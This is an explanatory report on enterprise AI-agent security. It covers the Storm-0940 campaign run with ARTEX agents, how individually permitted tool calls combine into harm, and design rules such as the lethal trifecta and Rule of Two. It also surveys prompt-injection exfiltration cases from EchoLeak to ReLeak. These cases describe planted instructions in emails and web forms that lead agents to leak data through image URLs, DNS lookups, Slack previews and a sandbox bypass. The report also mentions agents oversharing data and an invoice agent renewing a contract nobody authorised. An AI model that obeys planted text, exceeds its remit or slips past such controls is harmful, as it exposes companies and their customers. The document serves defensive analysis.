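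Drift was useful to the thief because it held its customers' tokens, and any other product with the same connections would have been as useful. The chat assistant's model played no active part in the theft. A supplier's store of tokens can open many companies at once, each with the access the connector needed for its work, while an ordinary stolen account would have exposed only what one person could see at one company. Customers can end this access by revoking the token, but changing employees' passwords may leave it valid.

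Attackers can also get such credentials without breaking into a supplier, because developers sometimes leave them in program code by mistake. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (November 2026) reports that attackers used AI agents to search GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, for OAuth application secrets. OAuth is the standard system for issuing access tokens to applications. An application secret is the application's own password, so whoever holds it can sign in as the application.

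After the search, the attackers' agents used the applications to take further actions inside the affected organisations. A person could also search public code for secrets, and simple scanning programs have done so for years, but the agents added the step of using the secrets they found.

### Agents that the attacker runs

In the GitHub searches, the agents belonged to the attackers. Such an agent isn't hijacked, because it pursues the aim its operator gave it, and the victim may not use agents at all. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). ARTEX works with any AI model and coordinates a team of agents that can conduct a test from the first survey of the target to the removal of data, with little human involvement.

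Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (21 October 2026) attributes a large campaign using ARTEX to a group it calls Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group has been active since 2021, mostly to steal data. By September 2026, it had begun using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations in sectors from defence to finance.

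*Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that in October Storm-0940 first tried password spraying, in which an attacker tries likely passwords on many accounts. When that failed, the group turned the next day to ConnectWise, which sells software to firms that manage IT for other companies. Customers had already given one of its products, Cloud Backup, access to their Microsoft 365 tenants so that it could copy their data.

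Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that the attackers used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to get into systems where the application was installed. According to Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, this meant that no user had to sign in. The published figures measure several different things:

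| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 327 accounts at eight organisations | Targets of the password spraying, over four days ending on 14 October | Kapko, from Microsoft |
| More than 151,000 | Failed sign-ins during the spraying | Kapko, from Microsoft |
| More than 2,250 tenants | Tenants the group tried to enter with ConnectWise's application credentials | Burke, from Microsoft |
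| More than 1,000 tenants | Tenants with sign-in activity from the attackers' infrastructure | Burke, from Huntress |
| More than 300 tenants | Tenants in which that sign-in appeared to succeed | Burke, from Huntress |
| Under three hours | Time from first targeting to privileged access, in several cases across the campaign | Greig, from Microsoft |

None of these figures is a count of breached companies. Microsoft did not disclose how many tenants the group compromised, and it cautioned that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the group read or stole anything. The security vendor Huntress said that in some of its 300 cases the application wasn't present in the tenant, so the apparently successful sign-ins gave no access.

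Much of the press coverage led with a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. Microsoft gave this rate for the 2,250 tenants, but Kapko also gives it as the peak of the failed password spraying. The 151,000 failures over four days average about 26 a minute, so the peak was more than a hundred times the average. The speed achieved little, since Greig reports that nearly 98% of the activity ended in a lockout response, which a service gives when it has blocked an account after too many wrong guesses. If that share applies to all of the spraying, only about 3,000 of the 151,000 attempts got any other response.

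Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed, but that the group quickly gained lasting privileged access at many organisations, in several cases within three hours of choosing the target. Defenders who review alerts the next morning would be too late to prevent access in the fastest cases. The three-hour figure doesn't show how much the agents contributed, which would require a comparison with the same group using the same credentials without the agents.

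In some ConnectWise customers' tenants, the agents then explored the directory of users and applications, added credentials to applications, and changed identities, groups and privileged roles. These steps matter more than the sign-in because their effects can remain after the repair. ConnectWise shut down Cloud Backup and two other services on 17 October and began to restore them in phases four days later. But a credential the attackers added to some other application in a customer's tenant would keep working after ConnectWise had secured its own, so each customer had to search its own tenant. ConnectWise held training sessions every two hours, day and night, to show its partners what to look for.

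Dustin Bolander, whose companies manage Microsoft 365 tenants and insure IT service firms, told Burke that some tenants remained breached without their owners knowing. Such warnings help him sell his services, but the worry is reasonable because a credential an attacker adds looks much like one an administrator created.

It isn't clear how much of this the agents decided for themselves. Microsoft attributes the follow-on actions to AI agents working on the group's behalf. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* reports data consistent with Microsoft's account, and describes the activity as scripted tooling steered by an operator. Together, the two descriptions could fit anything from a nearly independent agent to a person using one to run familiar scripts faster.

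At least part of the method was old. Alger (2024) reported in *Chinese threat actor exploits credentials from password spray attacks* that Storm-0940 was already using passwords from a spraying operation that Microsoft had first observed in August 2023. Guessing passwords doesn't require a language model, so an agent is more plausibly useful once the attacker is inside, where each tenant has different users, applications and permissions. A fixed script may fail at the first unexpected setting, but an agent can read the result and try something else, in many tenants at once.

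Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), from late November, names six other groups that have used the same software, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, and describes ARTEX as speeding up work they already did. Greig adds that reports had linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions. ARTEX's developer said on 8 October that he had intended it for learning and research, and that he would stop releasing it publicly because of the misuse. Copies people had already downloaded would still work.

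Attackers may aim to cause damage as well as steal. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes agent-driven attacks on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The attackers used compromised service principals, the identities that applications use in Azure, to survey victims' systems, seek more credentials and delete resources.

### Compared with an ordinary stolen account

An attacker with a stolen login gets whatever its owner could do. Let *D* be the set of actions the attacker can carry out directly with the stolen access, and *G* the set they can carry out by way of an agent. The agent adds

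*G* \ *D*,

the actions in *G* that are not in *D*.

In BodySnatcher, access to an agent greatly increased what the attacker could do. An attacker who could otherwise do little more than send messages as someone else could use the agent to create an administrator. Someone who had stolen an administrator's working login would have gained nothing from the agent, because they could already create the new account in a few clicks. In the Google finding, the agent gave the attacker access to every other agent in the project.

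The agents used against ConnectWise's customers could do only what the stolen application credentials allowed, and a person with the same credentials could have done the same things. But the agents let the attackers work faster and on more tenants at once. That is a considerable advantage when one credential opens thousands of tenants, because a small team would struggle to explore them all by hand before the supplier noticed.

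What an attacker can do with a stolen identity depends heavily on its permissions, as an earlier intrusion shows. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a group, Storm-2949, that used stolen user accounts to take data on a large scale. The group also tried to add credentials to an application but failed because the accounts lacked the necessary permissions. Storm-0940, which came in through a highly privileged application, later succeeded in adding credentials in some tenants. Microsoft similarly concluded from the ConnectWise attack that a highly privileged application can give an attacker access well beyond the application's intended purpose.

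The same comparison applies to a company's own agents. If a thief steals a junior employee's account, an agent that runs with the permissions of whoever invokes it lets the thief work faster but gives no new access. If the agent instead runs with its maker's credentials or a service account, *G* can be much larger than *D*, and the platform will treat each of the thief's requests as the agent's normal work.

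## How permitted actions combine into a harmful sequence

When an attacker misleads an agent instead of stealing its credentials, every tool call still goes through the platform's access checks. Every check can work correctly and the run can still end in theft or fraud, because each check covers only one action and the harm comes from the combination of actions.

Permitted actions can combine into a harmful sequence without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from a company that sells agents, describes an invoice agent that detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on the subscription, so the agent tries to renew it. The business's rules may permit both the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask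 a manager, and conventional software would stop because the case falls outside its rules. The agent may instead infer that renewal supports its task and make the payment.

### What an access check leaves out

An access check takes an identity *i*, an action *a* and a resource *r*, and returns yes or no, whatever the purpose of the call or the origin of the data in it. Over a run of *n* tool calls, the platform establishes that

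allowed(*i*, *a*₁, *r*₁), allowed(*i*, *a*₂, *r*₂), …, allowed(*i*, *a*ₙ, *r*ₙ)

are all true. It doesn't follow that anyone authorised the sequence.

In the sales run, the agent read a colleague's note about a late payment and drafted an email to the hospital buyer. Both calls were proper. If the agent had copied the note into the email, the platform would have received the same two calls from the same identity and approved them.

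Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent that writes a report from company records. It might send the records to an outside service for processing, pass the draft to another agent for review, and email the result to someone outside the company. Each of these steps needs its own authorisation. Permission to open a document, for example, does not necessarily include permission to send it.

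*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can flow. A mailbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and strangers' text enters through it. The paper argues that the decision on each tool call should use both graphs, the delegation graph to determine what authority is available and the provenance graph to determine whether the content behind the call was entitled to use it.

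Outside text has to influence some of an agent's decisions, such as how many monitors to list on a price quote, so Zhou and Zhang separate influencing a decision from authorising it. A document may supply facts and a trusted directory may supply an address, but neither can authorise a further disclosure just by being in the agent's context. A tool call doesn't show whether a piece of text influenced the decision or was treated as authorisation for it.

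Agents also disclose too much when nobody is attacking them. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment, and the agent also sends the card number and security code. The researchers wrote requests designed to make five existing agents pass data from a tool that reads it to a tool that sends it. In 759 (32.48%) of the 2,337 tests in which the agent followed this path, it sent data that the user had not asked it to send and the task did not require. Nearly 80% of the fields sent in those cases were surplus.

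The 32% is not a rate for everyday use, because the requests targeted these paths. Language models also decided, by vote, what counted as surplus. Still, the result is a problem for anyone trying to catch hijacks by looking for emails that contain too much, since many such emails will be ordinary mistakes.

### The three ingredients of data theft

An attacker can steal data by misleading an agent only if the agent takes in outside text, can read private data, and has a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its usual name. Besides sending email, the agent can pass data to whoever runs a website by loading an image from the site or showing a link to it for the user to click.

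Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft, and SalesBleed is a later example from business software. According to Willison, the vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. A vendor can do that without first training the model to ignore planted text. But a company that connects tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination, and no single vendor can then fix it.

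Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta proposes, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a record or a setting. An agent that needs all three properties without starting a fresh context should not run autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through a person's approval or another reliable check.

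| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | Exposure to untrusted content | The same |
| What the agent can reach | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What the agent can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change state |
| Harm covered | Data theft | Data theft, unwanted actions and disruption |
| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Supervise the agent or start a new session |

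Suppose an agent reads invoices from outside and can edit supplier records but can't send anything out of the tenant. Willison's test doesn't flag this agent, because it lacks one part of the trifecta. It does have all three of Meta's properties, because editing a record changes state. A false payment detail could cost the company more than a leak. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of state changes for this reason.

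Willison also objected that Meta's diagram marked the pairing of A and C as "safe", because an agent that reads untrustworthy text and can change state may do harm without any private data. The definition of B partly answers this objection because it includes sensitive systems, and Meta's examples of agents with only A and C run in a test environment or a restricted sandbox. An agent that can change anything important therefore also has B.

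That reading keeps the rule consistent but leaves designers fewer options. In a company's live tenant, almost any useful write permission would count as both B and C, so the designer has to either keep outside text away from the agent or have a person supervise its actions. The sales agent had all three properties and updated the enquiry record without approval, so on a strict reading it broke the rule.

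Meta doesn't claim the rule is sufficient. A design can satisfy it and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Tools as a graph

A defender can draw an agent's tools as a graph, in which an arrow from one tool to another means that the first tool's output can supply the second's input. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines a source as a tool whose results may contain content an attacker controls, and a sink as a tool whose use may have a security-relevant effect. For example, a tool that reads email is a source, and a tool that sends email is a sink. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also separates trusted from untrusted reading tools. Tools that read contacts and drafts are trusted because the email program manages that data itself, while tools that read messages and attachments are untrusted because those can come from anyone.

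For data theft, the risk is a path of the form

outside source → private data → outbound channel.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes using a similar source-and-sink analysis for ChatGPT.

In conventional software, programmers decide which outputs feed which inputs when they write the code. In most agents, every tool result goes into one context, and the model can use any of it in the next call, so almost any tool that returns text can feed any tool that accepts text. To graph these connections, Lin and colleagues matched each tool's output type with the input types of the others, then had a language model discard pairs that made no sense together. Discarding those pairs suits a study of ordinary requests, but a defender should be more cautious about it, because a hijacked agent may combine tools in ways that serve no business purpose.

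Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security vendor Snyk, argues that a defender must consider every possible combination of tools. With *n* tools there are 2ⁿ subsets, which means 128 for seven tools and over a billion for thirty. Sorting the tools by role makes the job manageable. Suppose a support agent has these seven:

| Role | Items in the inventory |
|---|---|
| Intake points | Web form; support mailbox |
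| Private data sources | Customer accounts; contracts; past tickets |
| Outbound channels | Email to outside addresses; web requests |

A theft needs at least one item from each row, so there are

2 × 3 × 2 = 12

basic combinations to review. Of the 128 subsets, (2² − 1) × (2³ − 1) × (2² − 1) = 63 contain something from every row, but each of those 63 includes at least one of the 12.

Removing web requests leaves 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 combinations, and removing outside email as well leaves 2 × 3 × 0 = 0. Removing only one private data source would leave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The count reaches zero only when a whole row is empty. The outbound row is usually the easiest to empty, because a support agent is of little use without customers' messages or records, but without outbound access it can still draft replies for an employee to send.

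The inventory also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that an update may give a connector that only reads data today a write action or a new destination. If that created a third outbound channel, the company would have 18 combinations to review instead of 12, even though it had not installed anything.

The count is the number of combinations to review, and it doesn't measure risk. An attacker needs only one working path, so cutting the combinations from twelve to six doesn't halve the risk. If no attacker would have used the removed channel, the risk may hardly change.

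More importantly, the count leaves out harm done entirely inside the tenant. An agent with no outbound channel can still delete records, change payment details or close tickets that should stay open. The path for this kind of harm is shorter:

outside source → write action.

With two intake points and, say, four write actions, there are eight such pairs, and all eight remain after both outbound channels have gone.

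Defenders can also miss an attack path if they list products instead of actions. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read public reports filed by an attacker, open private code and publish the result in a proposed code change. An inventory that gives the connector a single line might record it only as a source of private data, and miss that it also reads untrusted text and can publish what it finds. Separate inventories of two agents may also miss a path that runs through a shared record, such as when one agent copies a stranger's text into a customer record and the other later reads it.

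Software can draw some of this automatically. Invariant Labs has released a scanner that looks for such "toxic flows", though its announcement gives no figures for how many it finds or misses. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks calls the method a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths, but *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) rates it "Assess", the firm's label for techniques worth exploring.

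### Unneeded tools and altered data

A path in the graph shows what an agent could do, and an obvious response is to give each run only the tools its task needs. How much this helps depends on the attacker's aim. Let *T* be the set of tools needed for the user's task and *M* the set needed for the attacker's aim. If *M* contains a tool outside *T*, the hijacked agent has to make a call that the task did not require. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a control-flow attack and gives the example of an agent that should summarise emails but instead sends money. Limiting the run to *T* stops this attack because the payment tool is unavailable.

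If *M* ⊆ *T*, the attacker needs only to change the data passed to a tool that the task already uses. He and colleagues call this a data-flow attack, and give the example of an agent that should summarise a text and publish the summary but posts the attacker's content instead. Limiting the agent's tools doesn't prevent this, since the agent needs its publishing tool to do the job. In the sales run, removing the email tool would stop the late-payment note from reaching the buyer, but would also block the quote. A log that recorded only tool names would be the same for the honest run and the hijacked one.

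A platform can check some of the data an agent sends to a tool, as well as which tool it calls. It could require the recipient's address to match the customer record, or a payment to match the purchase order. These checks work for fields with a known correct value, but there is no list of permitted values for the body of an email.

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between altering the data in a needed tool call and causing an extra call, and points out that one attack can do both. Limiting the agent's tools would block only part of such an attack.

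It is sometimes hard to say whether an agent has been hijacked. He et al. describe a user who asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The agent can do what the attacker wants while following the user's instruction exactly, and the researchers' defence does not try to stop such cases. This is a large exclusion for business software, where some agents exist to act on incoming requests.

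Most instructions give outsiders less control than that. In another of their examples, a user tells the agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's language may determine whether Alice or Bob gets the email, but the instruction doesn't allow the agent to email Carol. A company that writes its agents' tasks this narrowly can at least identify afterwards which choices it left to outsiders.

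### How automation increases the harm

An employee carrying out such a chain by hand would look at the screen between steps and might notice that something was wrong. An autonomous agent goes straight from one call to the next, and *ToolMinimize* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 20 tool calls for a single request, so a long chain can finish before anyone looks.

The planted text also stays in the context, and the model processes it again before every later call. Wen and colleagues measured the effect on undefended agents in AgentDojo, a standard test of such attacks:

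| Length of run | Text arrives in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 15.87% | 0% | – | – |
| 3 rounds | 40.26% | 35.00% | 0% | – |
| 4 rounds | 60.53% | 15.38% | 5.88% | 0% |

Text that appeared early in a run was the most dangerous, as in Rashidi's smaller test, and it succeeded more often in longer runs. Wen and colleagues attribute this to repeated chances to redirect the model. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed or ruled out from the table, because tasks that take four rounds differ in other ways from tasks that take two. If the length includes calls made for the attacker, a successful hijack also makes the run longer. Counting those calls would also explain the zeros in the final round, since a run that ends there has no later call to carry out the attack.

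One planted text can reach many agent runs, whereas a deceptive email to one employee usually misleads one person. If 300 runs read the same help article in a week and each has a 2% chance of following instructions hidden in it, the expected number of hijacks is 300 × 0.02 = 6. The actual number could easily be zero or several dozen, because the runs are not independent.

The harm may also come long after the agent reads the text that causes it. Some agents keep a memory between sessions, and Chu describes how a document retrieved in one session could alter that memory and affect unrelated work weeks later. In MINJA, an attack Chu cites, researchers used ordinary queries to plant false memories and succeeded 98.2% of the time, though that figure measures only whether the entries got into memory, not whether they caused harm. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey tests attacks that work across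 sessions, so the success rates published for agents are weak evidence about delayed attacks.

Permissions can change during such a delay. In Zhou and Zhang's example, someone withdraws approval for a queued message before it goes out. An automatic retry can also repeat an action when the first result is unclear. Stopping an agent may not stop other agents it has delegated work to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the agents that keep running "orphaned instances".

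Errors also gain credibility as they move from step to step. If a misled agent marks a supplier as verified, the next agent reads that status from the company's own database, where it looks like any other entry, and doesn't see the outsider's text that misled the first agent. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a chain of this kind from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. A hijacked goal leads to misuse of tools, then to cascading failures, and finally to people trusting the result too much.

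### Is this just excessive permission?

A security engineer might reasonably object that none of this is new. Programs with too much authority have always been open to misuse, and the standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions it needs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* states that the confused deputy problem is not specific to AI agents, and Surapani and colleagues say that none of the principles in their review is new. BodySnatcher also supports the objection, because an agent with narrower permissions could not have made the attacker an administrator.

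The objection is weaker when the task needs every permission involved. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy by comparing the agent with its user. If *R* is the set of permitted pairs of identity and resource, the failure occurs when

(user, resource) ∉ *R* but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

Running the agent with the user's own permissions stops it from doing anything the user couldn't do, but it wouldn't prevent the leak in the sales run. The employee may read the payment note and may email the buyer, so an agent with her permissions can do both. Comparing the agent's permissions with hers doesn't check whether the buyer should see the note.

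A task may not have a fixed minimum set of permissions. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent can process records locally or send them to a hosted service, and using the service discloses the records to another company. The permissions the task needs depend on the agent's plan, which it often chooses after the company has set the permissions.

A stronger version of the objection compares the agent with an employee. Staff also read strangers' messages, open confidential records and send email, and fraudsters regularly deceive them. OpenAI makes the same comparison, using the example of a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer's systems cap refunds instead of relying on the worker to catch every lie. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the same job would have.

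That advice is sensible, and it makes the problem look more like fraud than excessive permission. But agents differ somewhat from staff. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* considers agents particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them. Agents also work without pauses, and the same text can mislead many of them at once.

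According to TechRepublic, OWASP recommends "least agency", which limits an agent to the minimum autonomy its task requires. Least privilege would remove some of the support agent's seven tools, while least agency could leave them all in place and require a person's approval before the agent sends out private data. Neither principle directly limits the combined effect of a series of permitted calls. Surapani and colleagues call such limits aggregation bounds and list them among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. Information-flow control, which restricts where data may go based on where it came from, addresses part of that gap.

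## Published cases in which agents sent data out

Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published at least eight attacks that made an AI assistant or agent in Microsoft or Salesforce software send out a company's data. All eight were demonstrations, and neither the researchers nor the vendors have reported a theft from a customer. The vendors released fixes, but similar attacks kept appearing. SalesBleed in 2026 began with the same public form as ForcedLeak in 2025, and ReLeak began with an email, as EchoLeak had.

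### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material it retrieves from their mailboxes, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee, and a search may put that email into Copilot's context alongside confidential files. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) showed that a single email could make Copilot send some of this material to an outside server. Ravia led the research department of Aim Security, which sold protection for AI applications. The department reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and it became public that June as CVE-2025-32711.

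Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" if the victim doesn't have to open or click anything the attacker sent. The employee still has to use Copilot, because the email has no effect until an ordinary question brings it into Copilot's context. Aim's test email came up in answers on a variety of topics, so an attacker would not have needed to guess what the employee would ask.

The attack could take anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had retrieved. The context held only part of what the employee could open, and its contents depended largely on what the employee had asked about. The employee's browser sent the data out when it displayed Copilot's answer, because it automatically requested an image whose web address contained the data. Copilot therefore needed no email tool or other way to send messages.

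Microsoft had several safeguards against such an attack. A classifier screened incoming text for planted instructions, Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved sites. Copilot also listed its sources, which could have drawn attention to the email. Aim's researchers got past all of these safeguards, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

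Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In Ravia's stronger account, Microsoft had confirmed that no customers were affected. Customers would have had trouble checking either statement, because Aim's demonstration gave no visible sign of the leak to users or administrators.

Sources disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Ravia called it the first zero-click attack on a major AI application and proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for outside text that makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia argued that a precise name would help defenders build a precise protection, which Aim was selling. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, traces the image technique to a demonstration against a Bing agent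 in June 2023. It also points out that its chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, had shown a "0click compromise" of Microsoft 365 Copilot at a conference in 2024. Aim and Zenity both gain from having been first, but the technique for getting data out was clearly about two years old when EchoLeak became public.

### Customer emails and sales leads

In *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025), Zenity attacked a customer-service agent it had built in Copilot Studio for the test. The agent read emails from customers, looked up their details and replied. An outsider's email made it reply with other customers' data.

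The agent's job was to send replies, and the data left in a reply, so neither a link filter nor a shorter list of tools would have helped. Microsoft blocked the attack after Zenity reported it. The agent was a test model, so no real customer's data was at risk.

ForcedLeak followed almost the same steps as the ordinary sales run described earlier. Noma Security, another AI security vendor, published it on 25 September 2025. The attack began with Web-to-Lead, Salesforce's standard feature for such web forms, which stores each enquiry as a record called a lead. Apostol (2025), in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, explains that the attacker placed instructions in the form's description field. These instructions took effect when an employee asked the agent to process the lead.

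The data at risk included customers' contact details, the sales pipeline, internal communications and historical records, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. In Noma's test, the agent put email addresses from the database into an image's URL. When the system displayed the image, the email addresses were sent to Noma's server. The flaw's severity score was 9.4 out of 10.

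Part of the weakness was an expired web domain that attackers could have exploited. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of web addresses that limits where an agent's output can go. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, reports that enforcement began on 8 September, 42 days after Noma's report.

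In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce called the list a "defense-in-depth control" against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". That means the agent might still obey a stranger's text, but it should then have nowhere to send the data.

Noma also advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions. This is one of the few ways a customer could look for past attempts, since the planted text stays in the lead record until someone deletes it. Finding such text would not establish whether the agent had followed the instructions in it.

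### Three more attacks in 2026

Capsule Security, which sells security for AI agents, disclosed two attacks in April 2026 that started from public forms. ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520) affected agents built in Copilot Studio, and PipeLeak affected Salesforce's Agentforce. In both, the agent sent data out by email. The use of email matters for PipeLeak because Salesforce's Trusted URLs feature governs web addresses, not email recipients.

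OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that both vendors issued patches. Salesforce held that PipeLeak depended on how a customer had configured its agent. The entry also says the flaws were exploited in practice, but its text is AI-generated and credits Capsule's researchers with the discovery, so it is weak evidence that data was actually stolen.

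Varonis, which sells data security, found SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search that needed one click to exploit. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* explains that when an employee clicked a prepared link, Copilot could treat text in the link as an instruction, search the data the employee was allowed to see, and put what it found into outbound requests.

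The instruction therefore reached Copilot as though the employee had typed it, so a safeguard that screens emails and documents for planted text would miss it. The attacker could also choose what to search for, while the EchoLeak email depended more on what the employee asked. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists email messages, meeting details, private files and multi-factor authentication codes among the data the attacker could reach. A stolen code could help an attacker get into another account if they used it before it expired.

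Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. ThaiCERT knew of no active exploitation but still advised administrators to look for unusual Copilot search links and abnormal connections to Bing's image service.

### SalesBleed

Zenity published SalesBleed on 24 September 2026, almost exactly a year after Noma published ForcedLeak. Both attacks began with Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form, but Zenity's researchers also had to get past Trusted URLs, a control that Salesforce had begun enforcing after ForcedLeak.

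Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes a case in which an outsider with no login or stolen password submitted an enquiry containing hidden instructions. Salesforce stored the enquiry as a lead. The instructions had no effect until Agentforce processed the record as part of someone's normal work and followed them.

In Zenity's test, the General CRM subagent, which handled the request, could read leads and also accounts, which are records of customer companies and the business done with them. The agent followed the planted text, looking up company names and deal sizes and putting them into a web address. The Trusted URLs control should have removed that address from the agent's output, but a flaw let it through.

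According to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report based on Zenity's research, Zenity found two ways for the data to leave from there. It could leave when the employee's screen displayed an image, or when Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service, generated a preview of a link. Neither required a click. The data travelled in DNS requests, which computers make to look up the address behind a website's name.

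Zenity asked only for names and deal sizes in the planted text, but notes in its report that it could have asked for anything the subagent's record-search tool could reach. In a typical deployment, that includes accounts and contacts. An access check could not have distinguished the search triggered by the planted text from the routine search for an existing customer.

Zenity also used the agent to post phishing messages in a company's internal Slack channels. Some of the agent's Slack actions didn't ask the user to confirm a message or show who was behind it. Employees who distrust strange emails may well trust a message from their company's own agent. If one of them gave away a password, the attacker would have a stolen account, and fixing the data leak wouldn't secure it.

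| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Zenity reports the flaws to Salesforce |
| 18 August | Salesforce repairs the Trusted URLs flaw, according to Poireault; 三村 gives 19 August as the day the repair was confirmed |
| 20 August | Zenity's timeline lists labels showing who is behind a Slack post |
| 21 September | Confirmation of the last repair, which makes a user approve Slack posts first |
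| 24 September | Zenity publishes |

The August repair closed the data theft route 78 days after the report. Poireault treats that repair as the end of the matter, but the last of the Slack repairs took 112 days.

Zenity says the published attack no longer works, and 三村 found no sign in the public material that criminals had used it. The flaws have no CVE number. This made little practical difference to customers, because they had no patch to install, but a company that searches the CVE catalogue to review its past exposure won't find SalesBleed.

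The fix restored the restriction on outgoing data, but the agent still had to read what outsiders wrote in the form. Zenity warns that agents on other platforms can have "the same three ingredients sitting in the same place".

### ReLeak

ReLeak was a research demonstration by Cato AI Labs, part of the network security vendor Cato Networks. The lab's own account from 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), describes three attack chains that the lab uncovered. Cato knows of no criminal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the hackers in the headline were the Cato researchers.

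The lab was Aim's research department until Cato acquired it in September 2025, so the team behind EchoLeak had returned to the same product. The attack again started with an email that the employee never opened. When the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it, with access to the employee's emails, chats and files.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes three ways out:

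- **Images (CVE-2026-124115):** Copilot put data into an image's web address, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it on when it fetched the image. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November.
- **Saved files (CVE-2026-124132):** Copilot saved an Office document or PDF containing a link loaded with data. The data left when Microsoft's background systems processed the file. The fix came on 11 November.
- **Code (CVE-2026-78501):** Copilot can run short programs in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network access. The researchers got around the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6 out of 10, and fixed it on 17 September.

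Cato had reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft therefore took 28 to 50 days to fix the code flaw, which it rated critical, and 87 to 109 days to fix the image flaw. It made the repairs on its own servers and told customers they didn't need to act.

According to the subheading of Faisal's article, Microsoft said that no customers were affected, but the body attributes a weaker statement to Cato, that it knows of no affected customers. Cato's statement is safer to rely on because a research lab can't see what happened in other companies' tenants.

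### The cases compared

| Case | Entry point | Data within reach | Way out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (June 2025) | Email | Anything in Copilot's context | Image in an answer | Microsoft repaired its service |
| Copilot Studio demonstration (2025) | Email to a customer-service agent | Customer records | The agent's reply | Microsoft blocked the reported attack |
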